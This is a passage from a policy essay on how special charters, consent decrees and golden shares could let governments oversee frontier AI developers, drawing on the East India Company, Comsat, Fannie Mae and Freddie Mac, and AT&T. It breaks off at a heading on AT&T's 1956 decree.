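# Special Charters, Consent Decrees and Golden Shares as Models for State Oversight of Frontier AI Developers

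## How governments bind a private company, and how to tell whether it worked

Special charters, consent decrees and golden shares are legal devices that give a government a lasting right over a company that remains privately owned. Governments have used them on trading companies, telephone networks, airports and steelmakers. Artificial intelligence has revived interest in them.

Frontier AI developers are the few private companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate that the United States has five to ten of them and that a leading system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. They warn that such systems may soon help people mount large cyberattacks or build biological weapons. Governments also want these systems for their armies and economies. Yet ordinary company law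 gives governments no say in what these companies build or release. Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, whose corporation law governs only a corporation's internal affairs, meaning the relationship between its owners and its managers (State of Delaware, *About Delaware's General Corporation Law*).

### What company law covers

A company starts with a corporate charter (also called the articles or certificate of incorporation), which sets its purpose, its share classes and the powers of the people who run it. Under the Delaware Code's *Formation* provisions, anyone may create a corporation by filing a charter with state officials, and the charter can state its purpose simply as "any lawful act or activity". No official judges whether the company is a good idea. The owners may add almost any rule for managing the business that state law does not forbid. They may also make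 most clauses depend on an outside event, including a decision by another person or body, so they could in principle agree to a clause that depends on a regulator's finding.

The board of directors manages the company or supervises the executives who do. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions give the board that power unless the charter assigns it elsewhere. Shareholders normally elect the directors, and the directors hire and fire the chief executive.

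A share class is a group of shares with its own terms. The Delaware Code's *Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights* (2024) allows a charter to give each class full, limited or no voting rights, along with other special rights. Votes and profits can therefore go to different people, and a golden share depends on that separation.

A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest. Directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, loyalty forbids directors to enrich themselves at the company's expense or to break the law for profit, and care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. Under the business judgment rule, judges leave a decision alone, even if it turned out badly, as long as most of the directors had no conflict of interest and acted carefully and in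 good faith.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside stockholders' interests. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions also require them to weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The company must report to its stockholders on its progress at least every two years, but it need not publish the report. Only stockholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. The directors owe members of the public no duty on account of the public purpose.

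A July 2026 case, described in Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), clarified how much freedom this gives a board. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, was short of cash. Its board let two existing lenders convert debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the last funding round, which could raise their stake from about 25% to about 85%. Other stockholders sued. In an ordinary company, the judge would have examined whether the board had tried to get the best price reasonably available. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that this standard does not fit a public benefit corporation. He dismissed the suit because the stockholders had challenged only the search for a better price and had never alleged that the directors neglected the other interests. The form therefore frees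 directors from having to put price first, but it gives a government no way to make them put safety first.

### The frontier developers in December 2026

OpenAI runs its business through OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls that company and can appoint and replace all its directors, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Grinstein (2026) reported in *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* that OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026.

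Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is a publicly traded public benefit corporation. Anthropic (2026) announced that it closed its initial public offering on 20 November 2026, after selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. At that price, a stockholder would need about 24,100 shares to reach the $2 million threshold for suing over the public benefit.

Anthropic's share classes show how far voting power can be separated from economic rights. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five. The public buys Class A shares, with one vote each. Strategic business partners mostly hold Class N, which normally has no votes. Employees receive Class E, which votes on a few matters and pays nothing. A company belonging to the founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits. Class T, which also has no economic rights, belongs to the Long-Term Benefit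 Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company.

On paper the trust elects a majority of the board, but *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it directly fills only three of the seven seats. Other shareholders fill another three. The trust nominates the seventh director, subject to the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control.

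Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are ordinary listed companies, with no public benefit clause for their directors to weigh. Google printed its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but Ortutay points out that it had no legal force. SpaceX, which also builds AI models, went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

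### Where the state's right comes from

A hybrid arrangement is a legal device that leaves a company in private hands but gives the state a lasting right inside or over it. The main kinds differ in whether that right comes from a statute, a court order, a share or a contract.

A legislature or sovereign grants a special charter to one named company, giving it privileges in return for duties. The state helps write the charter and can set the company's duties before the company exists. Under Delaware's general corporation law, by contrast, the founders write the charter and the state files it.

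A consent decree is a settlement between the government and a company that a court issues as its own order. Typically the government sues or prepares to, the two sides negotiate, and a judge approves the text. If the company later breaks the terms, the judge can punish it for contempt of court, and the government does not have to prove its original case.

A golden share is a share with little or no economic value that lets its holder, usually a government, veto listed decisions. *With his 'golden share' in U.S. Steel, Trump turns to a mechanism* (Hult, 2025) traces the term to Britain in the 1980s, when Margaret Thatcher's government was selling state companies and wanted to keep some say in how their new owners ran them. The veto is normally attached to a class of shares, so it survives when the other shares change hands.

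An equity stake is ordinary ownership of part of a company, with a claim on its profits and sometimes votes. The US government took controlling stakes in car makers during the 2008 financial crisis, and Hult notes that such American holdings have been temporary. The influence of an ordinary stake depends on its size, so a government with 10% of the votes can be outvoted on every decision. A golden share lets a government prevail on the listed subjects but gives it no special say on others.

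A national security agreement is a contract in which a company accepts conditions so that the US government will allow a foreign investment. The company signs because the likely alternative is a blocked deal. Such an agreement can also give the government a golden share, as the one with Nippon Steel, the Japanese buyer of U.S. Steel, did in 2025.

Ordinary regulation, by contrast, binds every firm that fits a general description. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required safety plans from developers whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a better trigger would be a feature of the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research. Either way, the rule applies to every company that crosses the threshold, and lawmakers can change it without any company's agreement. At the other extreme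 is full nationalisation, in which the state takes over the company, appoints its managers and bears its losses. The state then needs no list of decisions reserved for it, because it controls all of them.

### The test of constraint

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test of Anthropic's promises will come if public benefit "becomes costly". The same test suits rights held by governments. An arrangement constrained a company if it made the company accept a loss it would otherwise have avoided, such as a payment, a delayed product or an abandoned merger. Signing the agreement does not count, nor does hiring a compliance officer whose salary is trivial to the company.

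Legal power alone is not enough to pass the test. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board used its undoubted right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Altman was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The test also does not show whether a constraint did the public any good, since a company can bear a heavy burden that helps nobody.

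### Five questions and an invented factory

Whether a right can constrain a company depends largely on what triggers it, what the state can see, who decides, what penalty follows, and how long the right lasts. In an invented example, a government sells Northmark, the country's only maker of railway brakes, and keeps one share that lets it veto the closing of the main factory. The new owners could save 40 million a year by moving the work abroad.

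Because the clause applies to "closing" the plant, the owners might keep it open with thirty of its nine hundred workers and move the rest of the production overseas. A clause that covers any cut in output of more than a quarter would stop this, but it would also apply to cuts caused by an ordinary slump in orders.

The ministry also needs to know what Northmark is doing. If Northmark has to give ninety days' notice of a closure and send in monthly output figures, officials have time to act. Without those duties, they may not learn of the closure until the machines are gone.

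Either a minister or an independent panel could decide whether to use the veto. A minister can move quickly but might give up the veto in exchange for a new plant in a marginal constituency, or to please a foreign ally. A panel is slower but harder to lobby, and its members would not answer to voters if a town lost its employer because of their decision.

Suppose the penalty for ignoring the veto is a single fine of 15 million. The owners would recover that in under five months, so they would pay it and close the factory. A rule that voids any closure without consent, backed by a court that can order the directors to reverse it, would deter them much more.

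If the share expires after five years, the owners have a reason to stop replacing machinery and close the factory in the sixth. Even a permanent share may fail if they can sell the factory to a new company whose charter has no such share. One gap like this can be enough to defeat the veto, as the small fine does, however carefully the lawyers drafted everything else.

### Why proof is hard

If the Northmark factory is still running ten years later and the government has never used its share, the public record will not show whether the veto worked. The owners may never have wanted to close the factory, or they may have wanted to but never asked because they expected a refusal. The veto made a difference only in the second case. A veto that the government has used is better evidence, but not conclusive, because owners sometimes threaten a closure they do not intend in order to win a subsidy.

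A company's own account is weak evidence of whether an agreement constrains it. Nippon Steel's chief, Eiji Hashimoto, told reporters in 2025 that the U.S. Steel golden share had been his company's idea and added, "We won't be constrained in pursuing anything we do." If he meant it, the company had promised only what it already planned. But Nippon Steel's shares had fallen about 8% that week, by Hult's figures, so he had reason to reassure investors. A company that wants credit for good behaviour has an incentive to exaggerate its constraints.

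A high rate of compliance with consent decrees and national security agreements may also reflect easy terms, because companies negotiate for terms they can accept. The most informative cases are those in which the company had a reason to resist. In these cases, researchers can examine the company's plans from before the arrangement, compare it with similar companies that were not bound, and see what happened when the arrangement ended. If Northmark closed its factory a month after the share expired, that would be strong evidence that the share had kept it open. If rival brake makers closed theirs while the share was in force, that would be weaker evidence, since their costs and customers might differ.

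Oversight of AI developers will probably be harder to judge than oversight of factories, because anyone can see when a factory has closed. A developer that releases a model two months late may have been obeying a safety condition, repairing a fault or waiting for computing capacity, and only someone with access to its internal records could tell which. A government's right to inspect those records therefore matters for judging whether an arrangement worked as well as for enforcing it.

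## Special charters: the East India Company, Comsat, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

In return for its public duties, a company with a special charter usually gets a monopoly, a public guarantee of its debts or the ability to borrow cheaply. The government spends little at the start, but customers pay higher prices under a monopoly, and taxpayers cover guaranteed debts if the company fails.

The bargain also lets the state enforce the duties by threatening to revoke the privilege. Suppose a monopoly adds 100 million a year to a company's profits and the duties attached to it cost 30 million. The owners gain 70 million a year from the charter, so they would rather perform the duties than lose it. They would also find it worthwhile to spend several million a year lobbying legislators to renew the monopoly and lighten the duties. A more valuable privilege strengthens both the state's threat and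 the owners' incentive to lobby, and a federal charter for AI developers would have the same weakness.

### The East India Company and the rescue of 1773

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave it the sole right to English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope for fifteen years. Later rulers and parliaments extended that right, and for much of the eighteenth century they charged the Company for extensions. In 1730 the Company paid the government £200,000 and accepted less interest on an old loan to the state. In 1744 it lent a further £1 million at 3%. These negotiations hardly touched on the Company's conduct in Asia. Bowen (2009) finds in *The policy-makers* that before 1772 or 1773 few members of Parliament thought they had any role in Indian affairs.

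By then the Company governed a large part of India. Its victories at Plassey in 1757 and Buxar in 1764 gave it control of the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, according to UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company*. Its officials grew rich on private trade and on presents from Indian rulers. When famine struck Bengal in 1769 and 1770, millions died, and the Company went on collecting the land tax. Ministers in London wanted a share of the revenue, and the Company agreed to pay the Treasury £400,000 a year from 1767.

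The Company could not keep this up. Its stockholders had voted themselves a dividend of 12.5%, its warehouses held a huge stock of unsold tea, and a banking panic in June 1772 dried up its credit. It asked the government for help, and in 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million and forbade any dividend above 6% until it repaid the money. The limit cost the stockholders money, although the Company had run out of cash and would have had to cut its dividend anyway. Parliament also suspended the annual payment and let the Company ship tea directly to the American colonies, where protesters in Boston threw a consignment into the harbour that December.

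Parliament attached conditions in a second law, the *Regulating Act*, whose preamble states that the Company's charters lacked "sufficient force and efficacy to prevent various abuses". The Act put a governor-general and a council of four in charge of the Company's territories, and Parliament named the first five men. The directors had to give ministers copies of what their officials wrote from India about war, government and revenue. The Act also banned the taking of presents.

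After 1773 ministers could see much more of the Company's affairs, but they still could not give it orders. Three of the four councillors arrived from England hostile to the governor-general, Warren Hastings. He had one vote in five, and they outvoted him for about two years. Parliament had appointed the council, but it was several months' sail away and left the members to settle the dispute themselves.

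### The Board of Control

William Pitt's India Act of 1784 gave ministers the power to direct policy through the Board of Control, a committee of six government appointees who could read and rewrite the Company's political letters and send orders of their own. *The East India Company 1784-1834* (Philips, 1940) describes how the Board drafted the most sensitive orders and a Secret Committee of no more than three directors passed them to India, so the other directors did not need to know. Stockholders lost their power to overturn a decision on which the Board and the directors agreed.

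Pitt let the directors keep the valuable power to choose the young men who went to India as civil servants and army cadets, because he wanted ministers to have "as little means of corrupt influence as possible". The directors also had the legal right to nominate people for the highest posts, such as governor-general, but in practice ministers usually made the choice and the directors could only object.

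In a thesis on the system, Chandra calls it a "dyarchy", meaning rule by two bodies whose powers overlap. Philips thinks how well it worked depended on whether the Board's president and the Company's chairman were courteous to each other. He credits the Board and the directors with a steady and mostly agreed policy against conquest, but the men in India did not always follow it. Lord Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, conquered a great deal of territory and added some £20 million to the Indian debt. A letter from London took around half a year to reach him. Ministers kept him in office for years even though the directors opposed his wars. In this case the state had the legal right to stop the company's expansion but did not want to use it.

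### What the renewal dates achieved

Parliament's strongest power over the Company was to let the monopoly lapse. Under the *East India Company Act 1793*, the monopoly ran for twenty years from March 1794, after which Parliament could end it on three years' notice. The Company gave up little for the 1793 renewal beyond some cargo space on its ships, which it had to set aside for private traders.

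The next renewal was much harder for the Company. Because the charter had a fixed expiry date, its opponents could organise around it. Merchants in ports such as Liverpool and Glasgow, and manufacturers who had lost European customers in the war with Napoleon, petitioned Parliament in large numbers. The Company was also short of money, and the public had learned in 1811 how bad its finances were. The Charter Act of 1813 opened trade with India to other British merchants and left the Company with a monopoly only on tea and on trade with China.

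Private merchants soon carried most of the India trade. British exports of cotton cloth to India grew from less than a million yards in 1814 to more than 50 million in 1835. The Company had fought to keep its monopoly, so the 1813 change meets the test of constraint. Whether it benefited the public depends on which public is meant, since it helped Lancashire mill owners but ruined many Indian weavers, who had no vote on it.

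In 1833 Parliament also ended the China monopoly and ordered the Company to wind up its trade. It would continue only as the government of British India. Stockholders would receive an annual dividend of 10.5%, about £630,000 a year in total, and Indian taxpayers would pay it. Ministers agreed to a £2 million fund as security for the dividend. They refused the Company's request for a larger one but dropped a proposal to let the Board veto the recall of a governor. In 1844 the directors used their recall power to remove the governor-general, Lord Ellenborough, a former president of the Board.

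Parliament paid little attention to India between these dates. Philips notes that it held no debate on the annual East India budget after 1807, and that after a brief discussion in 1813 it dropped the subject of India for another twenty years. Even for the renewal bills, the Board and the Company's chairmen agreed the details before the bills reached Parliament.

### Members of Parliament with India stock

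Many of the people who decided on the charter's renewal had a financial interest in it. Philips finds that 60 to 100 members of Parliament usually held Company stock, and that 45 of the 110 men who served as directors between 1784 and 1833 sat in the Commons. Some directors used the jobs they controlled to keep their seats.

He also counts a wider group of members of the House of Commons with East Indian interests and compares its size with the directors' success in getting their way. The group had 60 members in 1784 and 103 in 1806, almost a sixth of the House. The directors' influence was at its height between 1802 and 1806, when they forced their foreign policy on the governments in India. The group then shrank, falling from 62 members to 45 in the elections between 1830 and 1834, as the Company lost the last of its trade.

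The match is striking but does not prove that the votes decided the Company's fortunes. A company in decline also attracts fewer ambitious politicians, and wartime debts and the free-trade movement would have hurt the Company whoever sat in Parliament. Philips adds that these members seldom acted as an organised party except on Indian business, though that was when the Company needed them.

Influence also ran in the other direction. Henry Dundas, the Board's dominant figure until 1801, used the government's influence among the stockholders to help his candidates become directors. As a courtesy, the directors began giving the Board a share of the Company's appointments each year. They divided the appointments into 28 parts: two for the Board, two each for the chairman and his deputy, and one for every other director. Philips estimates that an ordinary director's share would have fetched £5,000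 to £6,000 a year if he had sold it, which the rules forbade. By that measure the Board's share was worth more than £10,000 a year, which gave the Board a good reason to leave the Company's system of appointments alone.

In 1833 Parliament decided that the East India Company's directors should nominate four candidates for every civil service post and that an examination should pick the best. The directors appointed about 40 civil servants a year, so the scheme would have required 160 candidates. They objected to the college that was to train the candidates and asked for delay. One president of the Board of Control distrusted the scheme and did not start it. His successor obtained a law in 1837 that made it optional, then told the directors that he did not intend to change anything. Philips writes that the directors, with the Board's connivance, had "cleverly and quietly cheated Parliament".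 They kept their patronage until Parliament removed it at the next charter renewal, in 1853. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, Parliament transferred the government of India to the Crown.

Philips nevertheless makes a good case for the directors. Wellesley and others accused them of caring only about dividends and jobs. But Parliament had fixed the dividend, at 8% in 1784 and 10.5% in 1793, and it came from the safe profits of the China trade. Conquest did give the directors more jobs to hand out, from an average of 134 cadets a year before Wellesley's wars to 338 during them, yet they opposed the wars. Parliamentary inquiries found that the Company's trade had been subsidising its government in India, not the reverse, as its critics assumed. The Board's presidents usually knew little about the country, and most of those who did well used the job as a step to a better one. One director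 complained that after 1833 the Company's men would be only "a screen interposed between the Government and the British people", which would let ministers give the orders while the Company took the blame.

### Comsat and the three presidential directors

The United States used a special charter for a new technology in 1962. That July, a government rocket launched Telstar, a communications satellite built by the telephone company AT&T. Some senators wanted the government to own any permanent satellite system because taxpayers had paid for most of the research, while the telephone companies wanted to own it themselves. *Organization and Control of Communications Satellites* (Levin, 1965) describes the resulting law as a compromise. Congress rejected government ownership, and it neither gave the system to the telephone companies alone nor excluded them. Opponents filibustered the bill until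 the Senate voted to cut off debate, for the first time since 1927.

The Communications Satellite Act created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, to build and run the American part of a worldwide satellite system. Title III of the Act makes it a for-profit company, not a government agency. Comsat would be the only American partner in the system, and NASA would launch its satellites if Comsat paid. In return, Comsat had to build the system quickly, give all telephone and telegraph companies fair access, and consider poorer regions as well as rich ones. The charter had no renewal date, but Congress kept the right to amend or repeal it at any time.

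Government influence over Comsat was strongest at the start. With the Senate's consent, the president chose the incorporators, who set up the company and served as its entire board until the first annual shareholders' meeting. Kennedy asked Philip Graham, publisher of the *Washington Post*, to be their temporary chairman, and offered them the help of government lawyers. The president also had to approve the company's articles. According to a recorded interview with David Melamed, published by COMSAT History, the early board knew that satellites could carry telephone calls but not whether the business would be profitable. The board had to plan experiments to find out, and then arrange the sale of stock.

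The Act reserved half of that stock for communications carriers, mainly telephone and telegraph companies. When Comsat sold its shares in 1964 for $200 million, AT&T bought about 29% of them. The carriers and the public shareholders each elected six of the permanent board's fifteen directors. The president appointed the other three, with the Senate's consent, for three-year terms. *Public Law 91-3*, a 1969 amendment, kept the three presidential seats but reduced the carriers' share of the rest if their holdings fell.

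The three presidential directors had one vote each, like the other twelve directors, who could outvote them on any subject. The Act gave them no veto and no staff, and did not require them to report to the White House. The first three already had demanding jobs. George Meany was the country's leading trade unionist, Clark Kerr was president of the University of California, and Frederic Donner was chairman of General Motors.

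There is very little evidence that the presidential directors ever changed a decision. The best candidate is Comsat's early choice of satellite. AT&T had favoured a fleet of satellites in fairly low orbits, while Comsat began with a single one, Early Bird, which stayed above the same spot on Earth and went into service in 1965. But NASA had already shown that such an orbit worked, Comsat's engineers had good reasons of their own to choose it, and nothing suggests that the public directors determined the choice. Earlier, the Union Pacific Railroad also had government directors, from the 1860s, and they failed to stop its insiders from overpaying Crédit Mobilier, a construction company in which those insiders held shares.

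A dispute about Alaska shows how politicians tried to influence Comsat when they were unhappy with it. In September 1969 Senator Mike Gravel accused the company of a deliberate campaign to undermine satellite service to his state, according to press reports collected in *Domestic Satellite*. James McCormack, Comsat's chairman, replied that he disagreed "100 per cent" and was looking for a system that Alaska could afford. Gravel wrote to McCormack and introduced a bill to let states own ground stations. He seems to have expected more from changing the law than from the three directors the president had appointed to the board to look after the public.

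### The regulator did more than the directors

Most of the documented constraints on Comsat came from outside its board. The U.S. Congress's *Public Law 87-624* (1962) required the president to continuously review the company's activities. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies, supervised Comsat's charges, purchasing and raising of new capital. If the company acted inconsistently with the law's purposes, the attorney general could ask a court to order it to comply.

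The FCC acted against Comsat's wishes several times. In 1966 it decided that Comsat should normally sell its circuits to the carriers and not directly to big customers such as broadcasters, which protected AT&T's business at Comsat's expense. Comsat also argued that the Act gave it the sole right to run satellite service inside the United States, but in 1972 the FCC opened that market to any qualified company. The FCC also required AT&T to give up its stake in Comsat, and AT&T sold its shares the following year. In 1975, after a ten-year inquiry, the FCC ordered Comsat to lower its rates, and the company challenged the order in court.

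The charter's ownership limits also constrained Comsat. The defence contractor Lockheed Martin agreed to buy the company in 1998, but the Act did not allow one buyer to own all of it. Lockheed bought 49% in 1999 and could complete the purchase only in August 2000, after Congress had changed the law. The rule delayed a merger that both companies wanted by about two years, although by then the system it protected no longer needed it.

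The FCC was biased too. Its 1966 ruling protected the established telephone companies from a cheaper competitor. The agency had dealt with AT&T for more than thirty years, which helps explain the ruling. Half of Comsat's stock also belonged to companies whose undersea cables competed with its satellites, so six directors had an interest in slower progress, twice as many as the President appointed.

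Comsat nevertheless did what Congress had created it to do. Intelsat, the international partnership it managed, grew from 19 member countries in 1964 to 109 in 1983, and had satellites over the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian oceans in time to carry pictures of the first Moon landing around the world. Comsat's own anniversary booklet, COMSAT (1978), claims that the company went far beyond its responsibilities under the Act. The booklet is a self-interested source, but the network's growth supports much of this claim. Building a worldwide system also served Comsat's commercial interest, so the charter did not need to force the company to do it. When the public interest and the shareholders' interest conflicted, as they did over prices, the FCC had to step in.

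### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from banks and other lenders, which frees the lenders to make new ones. They pool many of the loans into securities and promise to cover investors' losses if borrowers default. They keep other loans and fund them by borrowing. Bureaucracy Times' *Born in Bailout* (2026) traces Fannie Mae to a federal charter of 1938 and calls its sale to private shareholders in 1968 a budget trick. The sale did take Fannie Mae's debts off the government's books when the Vietnam War was straining the budget. Congress created Freddie Mac in 1970, and investors could buy its ordinary shares freely from 1989.

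Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's charters gave them privileges that no bank had. They paid no state or local income tax and did not have to register their securities with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the Treasury could lend each of them up to $2.25 billion. They had to keep money flowing into home loans at all times and in all parts of the country, including loans to people on low incomes. They could not lend directly to home buyers or buy loans above a set size.

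Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac got their most valuable privilege from investors rather than from their charters. Investors assumed that the government would never let the companies fail, even though every security carried a notice that the government did not guarantee it. The two companies could therefore borrow at rates roughly 0.4 percentage points lower than a similar private company could. In 1996 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that this advantage had been worth $6.5 billion in 1995. By its estimate, about $4.4 billion of that reached home buyers through lower interest rates, and the companies kept the rest for their shareholders and managers.

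### Thin capital and a weak regulator

Capital is the shareholders' money in a business, and it absorbs losses before lenders lose anything. In 1992 Congress set Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's minimum capital at 2.5% of the loans they owned and 0.45% of those they only guaranteed. A bank had to hold at least 4% against ordinary home loans. Fannie Mae could therefore guarantee $100 of mortgages with 45 cents of capital, and a loss of 50 cents would use it up. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crisis, reported that by the end of 2007 the two companies owned or guaranteed $75 of mortgages for every dollar of capital.

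The same law created a regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight. The companies paid its costs, but it could spend the money only if Congress approved its budget each year, a requirement bank regulators did not face. The office could not raise the law's capital minimums on its own, and another government department set the targets for loans to poorer borrowers.

This arrangement let the companies put pressure on their regulator through Congress. According to the commission, they spent more than $164 million on lobbying between 1999 and 2008. The clearest example is from 2004, when the regulator was investigating Fannie Mae's accounts. The regulator later reported that Fannie Mae's lobbyists had worked with congressional staff to have the regulator investigated, and had tried to get part of its budget withheld until it had a new director. Lobbyists could not have threatened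 an ordinary bank regulator's budget in this way, because Congress did not vote on it.

The investigation went ahead and found that Fannie Mae had misstated its profits by billions of dollars, and that managers had collected large bonuses based on the false figures. In 2006 the company paid a $400 million penalty. It also had to hold 30% more capital than the legal minimum and stop enlarging its own portfolio of loans. Freddie Mac accepted similar restrictions after its own accounting scandal. These measures deprived the companies of much profitable business, so they count as constraint, but they came only after scandal had weakened the companies' allies in Congress. They also did not last. In March 2008, when other lenders were pulling out of the mortgage market, the regulator put the companies' duty to support housing in a crisis ahead of their duty to stay solvent, and cut the extra capital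 requirement to 20% so that they could buy more loans.

### Five seats out of eighteen

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac each had eighteen directors, five of them appointed by the president, a larger proportion than at Comsat. These five served one-year terms, so they had little time to learn a complicated business before they left or had to be reappointed. The law gave them no separate public duty, and they owed the company and its shareholders the same loyalty as any other director.

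Presidential appointees sat on the boards of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac during the years of false accounting and did not expose it. Presidents often used the seats to reward political allies, which gave the companies well-connected friends. The Bush administration stopped filling the seats in 2004, and Congress abolished them in July 2008.

Better directors would probably have made little difference. A presidential appointee who wanted more capital would have been asking for lower returns to shareholders, and the thirteen elected directors had the votes to refuse. The capital rules in the 1992 law constrained the regulator, and only Congress could change them. Because the charters never expired, Congress had no deadline for reconsidering them. Members introduced reform bills after the accounting scandals, but the companies lobbied against them, and Congress passed one only in the summer of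 2008, when investors were already losing confidence. The East India Company also had powerful friends in Parliament, but its rivals got a hearing every twenty years, when its charter came up for renewal.

### The rescue of 2008 and what followed

The July 2008 law replaced the regulator with a stronger one, the Federal Housing Finance Agency. On 6 September the new agency put both companies into conservatorship, which let it run them and gave it the powers of their directors and shareholders. The companies lost about $109 billion that year, more than all the capital they held at the end of 2007. The Treasury eventually put in about $191 billion. In exchange it received preferred stock, which has first claim on the companies' payouts, and the right to buy 79.9% of their ordinary shares at a nominal price.

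The government came out ahead in cash terms. By 2019 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had paid the Treasury about $301 billion in dividends, because the housing market recovered and the government took nearly all their profits from 2012 on. That figure doesn't account for the risk taxpayers took in backing more than $5 trillion of mortgages, which no private investor would have done in September 2008 for a 10% dividend.

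The commission concluded that the two companies contributed to the crisis but were not a primary cause of it. They followed Wall Street into risky loans, and their loans performed much better than those that banks had packaged without them. Among borrowers with credit scores below 660, which lenders regard as weak, 6.2% of the loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had bought or guaranteed were seriously delinquent at the end of 2008, compared with 28.3% of loans in private securities. The commission thought the government's targets for lending to poorer borrowers had contributed only marginally. One member, Peter Wallison, dissented and blamed government housing policy for the whole crisis. His argument is hard to reconcile with those delinquency rates, but he was right that the implied guarantee had let the companies grow far beyond what their capital could support.

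Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had also done much of what Congress wanted. A family in a small town could borrow on much the same terms as one in New York, and lenders everywhere could offer thirty-year fixed-rate loans because they did not have to keep them. After 2008, when private investors stopped buying mortgages, the two companies and other federal programmes financed the great majority of new home loans. The companies could do this only because the Treasury was paying for their losses, but without them the collapse in house prices would probably have been deeper.

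Shares in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac still trade, but the government has run both companies under conservatorship for eighteen years. *Fannie and Freddie Are Staying Put* (Kaufman, 2026) reports that they would need about $328 billion of capital to stand on their own, $187 billion for one and $141 billion for the other, because the Treasury's $192 billion stake does not count towards the requirement. In March 2025 Bill Pulte, head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, made himself chairman of both boards, so he supervises companies that he also leads. *Fannie, Freddie shares dip as Pulte's added role raises questions* (Martinez, 2026) reports that when he also became intelligence chief in June 2026, analysts expected a further delay in ending the conservatorship.

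The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman has urged the administration to end the arrangement by the end of 2027, warning that a future Democratic government could use the companies as a weapon (McAlinden 2026, *Democrats could weaponize Fannie and Freddie in future, says Ackman*). The same concern applies to either party. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is in less of a hurry, and said in October that the government would probably take up the question of ownership "the next year, the year after" (Mueller 2026, *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*).

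## Consent decrees: AT&T and Microsoft

A judge can enforce a consent decree and change its terms without a new law. Only a legislature can rewrite a special charter, and the capital rules in Fannie Mae's charter stayed the same for sixteen years while its allies in Congress delayed reform. Companies have usually agreed to consent decrees because they feared a worse outcome at trial.

### From complaint to expiry

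An American antitrust case begins when the Department of Justice files a complaint describing the conduct it considers illegal and the remedy it wants. The two sides can then settle at any point without the company admitting anything. When AT&T settled a case in 1956, the judge heard no testimony and decided no question of fact or law, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (1981).

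Under the Tunney Act of 1974, the public can comment on a proposed antitrust settlement before the judge decides whether it serves the public interest. Critics have long accused judges of approving whatever the Justice Department proposes. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that Congress tried to strengthen the judge's role in 2004, after the Microsoft case, but made only minor changes.

Once the judge signs, the government can check whether the company is obeying the decree. The *Modification of Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1982), which broke up AT&T, let officials who gave reasonable notice copy the company's records, question its employees and demand written reports under oath. A judge who finds the company in contempt can fine it until it complies and imprison the people responsible. Managers at AT&T's local telephone companies had to sign a certificate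 acknowledging this. Judges generally punish only the breach of a clear order, so vague wording gives a company a defence.

The court keeps authority over the case while the decree lasts. Either side can ask the judge to interpret or change the terms, and the 1982 AT&T decree also let the judge issue orders on his own initiative. Some decrees end on a fixed date, while others run until a judge or Congress ends them. Agencies and prosecutors also make their own settlements, in which judges play a smaller part.

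### The Kingsbury Commitment of 1913

AT&T's first settlement with the Justice Department took the form of a letter. Theodore Vail, its president from 1907, had been buying up independent telephone companies and had taken a controlling stake in Western Union, the main telegraph company. The department sued. On 19 December 1913 Nathan Kingsbury, an AT&T vice president, wrote to the attorney general offering to settle. According to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*, AT&T promised to sell its Western Union shares, not to buy competing telephone companies if the federal regulator objected, and to connect independent local networks to its long-distance lines. President Wilson (1913), in *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds*, called it "very gratifying that the company should thus volunteer".

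AT&T could keep the promise about Western Union with a single sale that anyone could verify, but the government twice relaxed the promise about buying rivals. History of Computer Communications' *Monopoly Asserted* reports that the attorney general announced in his 1914 annual report that local telephone companies could still merge into monopolies, even if AT&T owned one of the merging companies. In 1917 the government also let AT&T buy competitors as long as it sold the same number of telephone connections to other independents.

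Because the commitment was a letter, the government could loosen it without asking a judge or hearing from the independent companies it was meant to protect. OpenAI's 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general is also an agreement made outside court. A decree might not have saved the independents, because an attorney general who thought local monopolies were natural could have asked a court to change the terms, and a judge would probably have agreed. But the request would have been public, and AT&T's rivals could have argued against it.

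### AT&T's 1956 decree

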